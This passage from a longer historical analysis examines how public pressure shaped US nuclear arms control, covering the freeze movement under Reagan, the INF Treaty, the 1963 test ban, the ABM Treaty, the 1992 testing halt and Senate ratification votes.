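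Maar argues that the movement lost because politicians took up the popular word "freeze", won votes with it and then weakened the commitment behind it. Votes later that month are strong evidence for this, because legislators who wanted a real halt to new weapons could hardly have voted for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. On 24 May the House approved the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on nuclear missiles, and the Senate refused by 59 to 35 to delay a measure releasing money for the MX (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 113*, 1983).

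A stricter resolution would not necessarily have done better. One had already lost in August 1982, and part of the later majority presumably depended on the exceptions. The Senate was a bigger obstacle. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983) records that Kennedy's amendment failed on 31 October with the support of 40 senators. That was 27 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty, so the movement had won over the House but was apparently still far from the Senate support a treaty would require.

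### The campaign against the freeze

Officials took the movement far more seriously than the Senate vote count required. In the spring of 1982 they set up the interdepartmental Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group to win back the public debate. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, later told Wittner that he had chaired such a group, with people from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a Boston Review essay, Wittner quotes McFarlane's recollection of his orders. Everyone in the room and all their deputies had to make at least four public appearances within 30 days, and each trip had to include a college, a drive-time radio programme, a civic group and a talk show.

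McFarlane's stated reasons for the effort were that the movement could undermine support in Congress for new nuclear weapons and hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. He did not mention any fear that the Senate would approve a freeze.

White House memos that Maar and Peterson found in the archives discuss how to counter the freeze movement. One official, Red Cavaney, doubted that the administration could neutralise the movement and advised against mocking people whose objections were moral. Others proposed to split it. Catholic bishops opposed both abortion and the arms race, so talking more about abortion might draw Catholics away from the freeze. Cavaney also assumed that nearly all evangelical Christians would side with the president, but a poll found that they favoured a freeze by about three to one, as did the public overall.

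At a press conference in November 1982, Reagan suggested that the movement was serving Soviet interests, saying there was "no question about foreign agents" sent to help start and sustain it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed Forsberg's answer. Reagan's supporters traced the idea to a speech by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in early 1981, but she had published the *Call* ten months before that speech. Two Soviet guests did speak at the 1981 conference, but they showed little enthusiasm for a freeze and urged the United States to ratify an existing missile treaty instead. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee reported that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and an FBI report declassified in March 1983 confirmed this.

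Peterson thinks the accusation still raised some doubt. If so, the effect is hard to find in the polls, since average support for a freeze barely changed between 1982 and 1983.

### Changed language and earlier talks

The movement's influence is easiest to see in Reagan's language. On 17 April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." He may well have meant it, but his staff were thinking about the movement. James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the language of a freeze. Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

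Three weeks later, almost 16 months into his presidency, Reagan announced his proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) on long-range nuclear weapons in a speech at Eureka College. Santese traces the speech to the first meeting of the group set up to counter the freeze, and argues that Reagan had to make an offer before finishing the build-up he thought should come first. Miller had expected this during the debate, writing in *Nuclear Arms Control* that if the White House lost the argument over public opinion, it could be forced into talks much sooner than it wanted.

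Reagan would probably have opened some kind of talks eventually, because his officials had been working on a position and allied governments wanted negotiations too. The movement can therefore claim with reasonable confidence to have hastened the talks, perhaps by many months. It has a weaker claim to have shaped the offer. Reagan proposed to cut ballistic missile warheads by at least a third and to allow no more than half of the remainder on land, where the Soviet Union had most of its strength. Many observers thought he had designed the plan to produce a stalemate. A president under pressure to negotiate can satisfy much of the public by making an offer, even one the other side is unlikely to accept.

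The administration also complained that the freeze movement was damaging its bargaining position. As Lowenthal and Freedman summarise the argument, Soviet negotiators would learn from the resolutions what Congress was likely to accept, and might be tempted to bypass the president and appeal to Congress and the public. Nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government. The later talks on missiles in Europe were a fairly good test of the familiar worry that doves at home weaken a negotiator.

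### Money for weapons

Congress could also refuse to pay for weapons. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles and eventually got money for 50. Wittner attributes this to public resistance to nuclear weapons, but other objections also contributed. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 against paying to build the MX until the administration decided where to put it. Its members worried that Soviet missiles could destroy the MX on the ground, and Lowenthal and Freedman describe that opposition as unrelated to the freeze.

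The freeze probably led Congress to demand more from Reagan for the votes he still needed. According to Wittner, senators demanded a serious commitment to arms control in return for funding even a reduced number of MX missiles. McFarlane likewise said the administration had to have "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get the money. After the 1984 election George Shultz, the secretary of state, was still warning Reagan that Congress would not pay for key weapons without meaningful negotiations.

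This was more effective than the freeze resolution because a legislator could vote for the MX, claim credit for being strong on defence, and make the president negotiate in return. The missile's troubles also gave officials their own reason to want a treaty. Shultz recalled that the United States had great difficulty deploying new land-based missiles while the Soviet Union did it easily, which he saw as a strong argument for pursuing START.

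The wider build-up continued regardless. Even a complete freeze would have saved less than many protesters may have hoped. Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the request for 1983, out of a defence budget of $258 billion.

### Decline and the 1984 election

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its second debate on the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, which he presented as a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that defensive technology would be an excellent reply to supporters of a freeze. Santese argues that Reagan tried to take over the movement's language and hopes, and partly succeeded. Activists thought the shield would start an arms race in space, but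 they found it hard to organise protests against research that might not produce anything for decades.

The movement also suffered in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement based on Soviet good behaviour. Newspapers and television lost interest after 1983. Activists had also moved much of their effort from towns and churches to Washington, where, in Maar's view, politicians were free to dilute their demand.

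Support for a freeze held up in the polls through 1983, but the public's sense of urgency faded sooner. A movement that relies on people's fear has more difficulty mobilizing them once a president has learned to sound reassuring. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984.

The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan's strategists didn't think they could ignore the issue, although his eventual victory, with 59 percent of the vote and 49 states, looked like a verdict against the movement. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, remembered fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability", and during the summer he and his colleagues thought Mondale was within reach. In September Reagan gave a conciliatory speech at the United Nations and then received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House.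 By November he had made the difference between the candidates look smaller than it had been in 1982. Voters who wanted a freeze could choose him without feeling that they were voting for a nuclear war, and most had other reasons for their choice.

Forsberg's four-year plan ended with that election. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

### From a protest banner to a treaty

The binding limit of 1987 originated in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. The plan set off enormous demonstrations. Western European leaders pressed Washington to start negotiating, and after West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt visited in May 1981, Reagan agreed to give negotiation and deployment equal weight.

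He still needed something to propose. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who disliked most arms control, suggested the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union removed all its own intermediate-range missiles from Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union would give up weapons it already had in exchange for a promise not to deploy weapons the Americans had not finished building. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, Wittner collects officials' memories of the decision. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the proposal was not negotiable, which Perle did not regard as a drawback. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger hesitated because he feared that the Soviet Union might accept. Thomas Graham of the government's arms control agency later called the proposal "a formula for stalemate".

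Others involved remembered it less cynically but agreed that the protests mattered. Reagan wrote that his proposal came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". He announced it on 18 November 1981 at an hour chosen to suit European audiences. That evening a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

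The zero option was announced in November 1981, when the American press still regarded the freeze campaign as small and the White House was worrying mainly about Europeans. The American movement was therefore probably not the source of the proposal, whatever influence it had later.

Soviet leaders refused the offer, as Perle had expected. In July 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but the White House rejected it. At the end of the year Shultz warned Reagan that allied governments could not hold out against public pressure unless Washington made reasonable proposals. In March 1983 Reagan offered to let each side keep 300 warheads as an interim step toward zero, but that failed too. NATO began deploying the missiles in late 1983, so the European protesters did not win their immediate demand.

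Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and for some time he insisted that any deal on missiles in Europe depend on limits to Reagan's missile shield. He dropped that condition in February 1987. Shultz thought the administration could not back away from the zero option after defending it through years of protests, and that doing so would be "political dynamite". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December.

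Schelling noted that public statements can make it hard for a leader to concede, but Reagan's made it very hard for him to refuse an agreement. Some of the officials behind the zero option had wanted a proposal that would calm voters but that the Soviets would reject. Once the Soviets accepted it, the need to calm those voters became a reason to sign.

### Who ended the deadlock?

Wittner argues that popular pressure was the main cause of the period's nuclear agreements, and that the freeze campaign had achieved its aims by the early 1990s. But George Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, said in 1992 that the government had ignored the freeze crowd and that "peace through strength" had worked.

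Bush's argument has some merit, because by 1987 the United States had missiles in Europe to trade away, which it would not have had if the protesters had stopped their deployment. But Soviet leaders faced the same build-up from 1981 to 1985 without accepting zero, so a steady build-up can't by itself explain why their position changed when it did. Gorbachev and two senior Soviet officials, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, later denied that American military power had overawed them, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

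The change of Soviet leader explains the timing much better. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of the Western peace movement and often met its leaders. Wittner's best evidence comes from notes of a Soviet leadership meeting in February 1987, where Gorbachev described his concession on the missile shield as a response to "the state of public opinion around the world". These private notes are better evidence than Gorbachev's later public praise of the movement, but they are ambiguous, because he could have been yielding to foreign opinion or trying to win it over. In either case, a Soviet leader did not have to worry about voters.

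Reagan's own beliefs are the other serious explanation for the change in policy. Peterson notes that Reagan had belonged to a group favouring the abolition of atomic weapons in 1945 and that he never quite gave up the hope. As president he pursued abolition against the wishes of many of his advisers, and he was unmoved when conservatives called the INF Treaty appeasement. His behaviour after 1984 is especially hard to attribute to the freeze movement, because the movement was shrinking by then and he could not run for a third term. Peterson criticises Wittner for passing over the movement's lack of influence in those years.

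But belief and pressure can work together. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan suggested to Shultz that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go and see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The idea was Reagan's own and it horrified Shultz, but political trouble prompted Reagan to raise it, so the remark supports both sides of the dispute.

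The European protests therefore seem to have done the most to get the zero option proposed, while Gorbachev made agreement possible and Reagan's convictions made him willing to sign over the objections of his own supporters. The American movement helped to keep negotiations going, mainly through Congress, but it is difficult to show that the INF Treaty would have failed without it. A freeze on new deployments in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out of Europe but left the SS-20s in place, whereas the treaty removed both.

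That outcome also counts against the warning that the freeze movement would weaken the American bargaining position. Soviet leaders could have waited for protesters in the United States and Europe to win them better terms. Instead, they accepted nearly the same terms that Perle had chosen because he expected them to refuse.

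## When has public pressure ended in a binding limit?

The freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons all at once, and Reagan never agreed to it. Three American campaigns with narrower targets ended in binding limits. Fear of radioactive fallout helped produce the 1963 test ban treaty. Suburban residents who didn't want nuclear-armed missiles near their homes started a fight that ended in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1992, after seven years of campaigning, Congress halted American nuclear tests by statute.

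### Fallout

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, one American bomb tested in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons, when its testers had expected 8. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them.

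Americans soon began to see nuclear testing as a danger at home. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and the appearance in wheat and milk in 1959 of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. A tentative government study in 2001 concluded that the fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

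The most important campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, led it with the Quaker Clarence Pickett. One of its advertisements showed the famous pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl, over the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Thousands came to its rally in New York in May 1960, where the speakers included a former Republican presidential candidate and a socialist.

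President Dwight Eisenhower was interested in stopping nuclear tests. He complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials insisted that testing kept the United States ahead, and he was reluctant to overrule them. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put Washington under heavy pressure. That summer an international conference of scientists concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. Eisenhower then offered to halt testing for a year. All three nuclear powers stopped that autumn, and the halt lasted until 1961.

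American opinion seems to have followed the decision to halt nuclear testing as much as caused it. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *Public Support for a Test Ban*, an advocacy group's summary of polls, puts approval at 28 percent in 1958. By late 1959, according to Boyer, 77 percent wanted the halt to continue. The comparison is rough because pollsters asked different questions in different years. Still, people may find it easier to support a limit once both sides are keeping it.

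The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. President John F. Kennedy still wanted a complete ban, but the negotiators could not agree on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on Soviet soil each year. American officials had first proposed 20, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. In July 1963, after 12 days of talks in Moscow, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

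This was close to what some supporters of testing had wanted. In January 1959 John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that the United States ban atmospheric tests and continue testing underground until the inspection question was settled. The secretary of state rejected the idea because he thought it would let the Soviet Union break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame.

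### Eighty votes and four safeguards

Kennedy worked hard to sway public opinion. On 7 August he met a citizens' committee that Cousins was coordinating and promised it his full support. Common Dreams (2013) reports that 80 percent of the public opposed the treaty that month. If so, Kennedy and the committee reversed public opinion within weeks.

A week before the Moscow talks, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found a large majority for an agreement. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers gives 61 percent approval for 1963, and Burr and Montford write that the treaty had wide public approval by the time the Senate voted. These figures come from different questions and can't show whether support rose or fell between July and September, but they make a reversal of public opinion very unlikely.

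The expected vote in the Senate hardly changed either. On 29 July, before the committee met Kennedy, NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported that officials predicted 80 to 83 votes. FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) records that the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19 on 24 September, after defeating proposed reservations. The campaign may still have prevented losses. The New Zealand Press's *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963) reported that Richard Russell and John Stennis, both powerful senators on military matters, had come out against the treaty, and that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, was counting on a letter from Kennedy to calm others.

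Kennedy made different arguments to different audiences. At his news conference on 12 September 1963, he said the treaty would benefit "our children and children's children". His officials talked to the Senate about military superiority. *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today* reports that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" and that the treaty would keep them so.

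The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead. They supported the treaty in return for four promises, known as the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes them: the government would run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations.

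Not every military leader supported the treaty. According to Time, General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told senators in a secret hearing that it was against the country's interests. But *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Congressional Record, 1963) includes a speech stating that every witness before the main committee except the physicist Edward Teller thought the United States was ahead and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. A senator could therefore vote for the limit without believing it would end the country's lead.

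The government kept its promise to continue underground tests. Boyer finds that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

The movement faded almost at once. The Student Peace Union disbanded in 1964 after only 25 delegates came to its convention, which had drawn hundreds in earlier years. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. Clotfelter (1986), in *Disarmament Movements in the United States*, considers the campaign the most effective American peace movement, but adds that the treaty seemed to address mothers' fears of contaminated milk. These mothers had less reason to protest underground tests in Nevada.

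Historians and commentators disagree about how much credit the public deserves. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably could not have produced the treaty. The essay also cites the shock of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Burr and Montford also emphasise the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China. Soviet leaders worried about a West German bomb.

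None of these motives depended on American voters, but they don't explain why two presidents kept returning to a test ban from 1958 onwards when their own weapons experts objected. Public fear of fallout was probably a major reason. It had less influence on which tests the negotiators agreed to ban. A ban on atmospheric tests satisfied people who feared fallout, but it was also the ban that needed no inspectors and allowed the American weapons programme to continue.

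### Missiles in the suburbs

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's government decided to build Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming missiles. Hawks in Congress and the Joint Chiefs had pressed for it, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented it as a thin shield against the few missiles China might soon have, because he feared that a thick shield against Soviet missiles would speed up the arms race. The plan called for 672 interceptors (Lang 2015, *SMDC History*).

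The Army chose sites near cities even though the main interceptor's range of about 400 miles made this unnecessary. *Stopping Sentinel*, an account by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, attributes this to Pentagon officials who wanted to be able to expand the system into a full defence of the population. Eight of the first ten areas the Army chose to survey were near major cities. The proposed Seattle site was in a fort that the city had been planning to turn into a park.

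John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, learned about the plan from his local newspaper in October 1968. He and his colleagues studied the system for two weeks and then went to the press. On 15 November, two-inch headlines in Chicago reported on missile sites in the western suburbs. The scientists spoke at village meetings, gave more than a dozen television interviews, and handed out maps of the 60 square miles that an accidental explosion would flatten. In Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump, one resident who was worried about property values as well as accidents said, "We'd rather have the dump." At a meeting of nearly 400 people there, all but about 25 raised their hands against the site.

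The scientists objected mainly to the risk of an arms race, which they thought much more dangerous than a nuclear accident. They considered an accident unlikely, but had found that people listened when they talked about one. Primack and von Hippel defend this emphasis on accidents on the grounds that a missile attack on Chicago was perhaps no more likely. Even so, residents who mostly wanted the missiles moved might lose interest as soon as the government moved them.

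Politicians reacted quickly. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 1969, one member complained that Congress had heard the sites would not be near centres of population. On 29 January, according to nuclearabms.info, more than 2,000 people came to a public meeting near Boston, where opponents confronted the Army. Senator Edward Kennedy then asked the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to stop work. Even Dirksen, a firm supporter of Sentinel, suggested a more deliberate look at it. Laird halted the project at the end of February. On 14 March President Richard Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard, and made protecting American missile bases its main purpose.

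### How a funding fight became a treaty

Opposition in the Senate was weak before the protests. Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 470* (1968) shows that in June 1968 senators rejected a cut in Sentinel's construction money by 72 to 12. In October they voted 45 to 25 against barring spending on the system (Voteview, 1968). By August 1969 the Senate was evenly split over Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor.

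Other things had changed besides the protests. The Vietnam War had made military spending less popular, and Democrats could now oppose the system without opposing a president of their own party. The debate had also shifted to whether Safeguard would work. The Congressional Record shows that Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, told the Senate that an "impressive array of scientific skepticism" had persuaded him.

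Boyer thinks the debate was mostly among strategists, columnists and arms control specialists, and hardly involved the wider public. But he relies on a 1967 remark about the lack of public concern, made a year before the suburban protests. A Defense Department study of newspaper editorials supports Primack and von Hippel on this point. It found that papers that had backed Sentinel began to oppose it when the Chicago protests started. Residents seem to have forced the subject onto the Senate's agenda, and scientists then supplied the arguments that kept it there.

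Congress gave Nixon money for only two missile-defence sites in 1969. The next year the Senate Armed Services Committee, usually hawkish, refused four sites intended mainly for defence against China. Two more sites to protect American missiles barely passed, after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram from the chief American negotiator calling the sites essential to the arms talks with Moscow. In 1971 the committee refused a request for the option of defending Washington.

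In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side 200 interceptors across two sites. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he had accepted the limit because, after more than three years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would never authorise the full missile defence system.

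Congress had in effect changed what would happen if the talks failed. The United States would probably have only a few sites, while the Soviet Union could build as many as it liked. A treaty limiting both to two sites was better than that, even for a defence secretary who had wanted much more. The protesters had helped create this situation without asking for a treaty.

Hawks can also fairly claim some of the credit. Supporters of Safeguard called it a bargaining chip, and without Agnew's vote the United States would have had less to trade. This history doesn't show whether Moscow would have signed if Congress had already canceled the system.

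Neither the ABM Treaty nor the temporary agreement on missile launchers signed with it restricted the most important American advantage, missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The United States was already fitting its missiles with these warheads, while the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973.

### Congress stops the tests

After the House passed its heavily qualified freeze resolution in 1983, activists looked for one part of the freeze they might win and settled on testing, as Cortright (2025) describes in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*. Mikhail Gorbachev gave them a good opportunity in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to follow. SANE and the freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures in three months. From 1986, thousands of people travelled to the Nevada test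 site, where many committed civil disobedience.

The House voted 234 to 155 in 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, and passed similar measures in the next two years. The Senate refused each time. Gorbachev eventually gave up waiting and allowed Soviet tests again under pressure from his military.

The Senate's position changed after the Cold War ended. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a second halt to Soviet nuclear testing, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, continued it. France also stopped testing (*The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, thomasgraham.info, 2021). By July 1992 legislation to halt US tests had 52 co-sponsors in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), although the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, opposed it. The administration said it needed tests to keep weapons safe and reliable, but Cheney's own annual report described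 two planned tests meant to improve the weapons' performance in a war, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times.

The sponsors gave up some of what activists wanted in order to win moderates. The House had voted in June for a one-year halt. The Senate version, which James Exon, a hawkish Democrat, helped to sponsor, cut this to nine months but added an end date for all testing. League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992) sets out the terms:

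- no tests for nine months;
- then up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, only for the safety and reliability of existing weapons;
- no tests after that, unless the former Soviet side tested.

The Senate adopted the amendment by 68 to 26 on 3 August. The sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included money for Texas, President George Bush's home state, and he signed the bill reluctantly on 2 October.

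Cortright says Bush faced a veto-proof majority. The Senate vote was veto-proof, but the House passed its own version in June by only 237 to 167, according to the League of Conservation Voters, which was 33 votes short of two-thirds. The money for Texas may therefore have mattered more than Cortright's account suggests.

In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, von Hippel (2019) describes a meeting he attended where Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, heard their case. The law allowed a safety test only if it added a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The laboratories proposed one such feature, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, but the Navy didn't want it. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that it was vital to national security, and the laboratories seemed to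 have no specific worries about any weapon.

As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director then told O'Leary that they could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all wanted to test, but President Bill Clinton sided with O'Leary in July, and none of the 15 tests took place. The White House later set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and the laboratories spent part of it on computers and experiments that let them check warheads without exploding them.

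Cortright credits the law mostly to activists and their allies in Congress, while von Hippel puts more weight on the Soviet and Russian halts. The timing supports von Hippel's view. The movement was at least as strong in 1986, when the Senate refused, as in 1992, when it agreed, and the main change in between was in Moscow. But the campaign had kept the proposal in front of Congress for years, and Mike Kopetski, who led the effort in the House in 1992, had taken part in the Nevada protests.

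The statute banning US nuclear tests has proved a less certain limit than a treaty might have been. Accounts differ on which countries' tests would release the United States from the ban. The League of Conservation Voters mentions only the former Soviet side, while von Hippel writes of "other countries". On von Hippel's reading, India and Pakistan may have ended the ban by testing in 1998, and later presidents have simply chosen not to test. In the autumn of 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the military to resume testing, although his energy secretary said no nuclear explosions were planned for the time being. Cortright estimated that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more.

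### Why the leader and its rival both accepted

| | Test ban, 1963 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Testing law, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm at home | Fallout in food and milk | Missiles near homes, until Nixon moved the sites | Little, since tests were underground |
| Military and experts | Joint Chiefs in favour, with safeguards | Many scientists against the system; defence secretary accepted the treaty | Military and laboratories against; some outside scientists in favour |
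| The rival | Took on the same limit | Took on the same limit | Had already stopped |
| What the United States kept | Underground tests | Multiple warheads | Its tested arsenal and well-funded laboratories |

Visible harm made it much easier to recruit people who had never thought about nuclear strategy. It also let officials satisfy them easily, by moving the tests underground or the missiles to Montana. The 1992 campaign had no such harm to point to and relied on a smaller group of committed activists, who kept campaigning after the government made a partial concession.

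Military support mattered more for the treaties. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz consider the Joint Chiefs' backing necessary, though not always sufficient, for ratifying an arms control treaty. Congress passed a halt to nuclear testing without that backing in 1992, when sponsors could attach it to a spending bill that the president wanted. In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have made the halt permanent.

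The Soviet Union or Russia also showed restraint each time, so no American legislator had to vote for restraint by the United States alone. The freeze would have bound both sides too, but it would have stopped the new weapons the Pentagon most wanted, and Reagan argued that the United States was behind. Three successes and one failure are too few to prove which difference was decisive, though they fit the idea that a leading power accepts limits more readily when it can keep its lead.

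In these cases the rival accepted a limit it would normally have refused because it had something else to gain. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and could use the test ban to isolate it. The ABM Treaty stopped the United States from building a nationwide missile defense that might one day have weakened a Soviet attack. By 1992 Russia could hardly afford to test, so an American halt did it no harm and stopped an activity in which it could no longer compete.

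## Why do treaties with public support fail in the Senate?

In October 1999 the U.S. Senate rejected a permanent ban on nuclear testing that 70 to 80 percent of Americans favoured. Such outright defeats are rare. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia after 1945, sometimes alongside other countries. The Senate approved 13, mostly by very wide margins. The party figures below are percentages of the senators who voted.

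| Agreement | Signed | President's party at signing | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Democratic | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Democratic | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Democratic | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
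| Interim agreement on missile launchers (SALT I) | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| SALT II | 1979 | Democratic | No vote | – | – |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Republican | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
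| START I | 1991 | Republican | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | 1993 | Republican | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Democratic | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Republican | Unanimous | 100% | 100% |
| New START | 2010 | Democratic | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

Accounts differ slightly on how many Democrats voted for New START. Kreps and colleagues put Democratic support at 90 percent, but Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, finds that every Democrat voted for it. Only Jeong's account is consistent with the total of 71 votes in favor.

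Through START II, at least three-quarters of the Republican senators voting supported each agreement that reached a vote. Since then, they have unanimously backed a treaty signed by a Republican president and mostly opposed two signed by Democrats.

### What the record leaves out

These votes make the Senate look easier to satisfy than it is. As Jeong points out, presidents are unlikely to submit a treaty unless they expect overwhelming support, so the treaties that reach a vote tend to pass comfortably. The Senate has rejected only seven treaties of any kind since 1920.

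A treaty can also wait years for approval and then pass by a wide margin. In 1974 and 1976, the United States signed two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions, but the Senate did not approve them until 1990, when it voted 98 to 0 for each. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons, counts as neither approved nor rejected because President Carter withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

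Other limits fail without a Senate vote because negotiators never ask for them. Kreps and colleagues report that the Nixon administration did not seek a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in 1972, partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not support one. An arms treaty is very unlikely to pass the Senate without the Joint Chiefs' support, so the difficulty of winning approval probably helped to exclude the limit that would have required the United States to give up the most.

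### Versailles, 1919–1920

The most famous treaty the Senate rejected is the Treaty of Versailles, which set the terms of peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations. National opinion polls did not yet exist, but 32 of the 48 state legislatures passed resolutions in favour of the treaty, according to Roads to the Great War (2023).

The dispute was mainly about Article 10 of the League's covenant, in which members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against attack. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican Senate majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that this promise could draw American soldiers into other countries' wars. He proposed 14 reservations, including one that preserved Congress's power to declare war. About a dozen senators, known as the irreconcilables, opposed joining the League on any terms.

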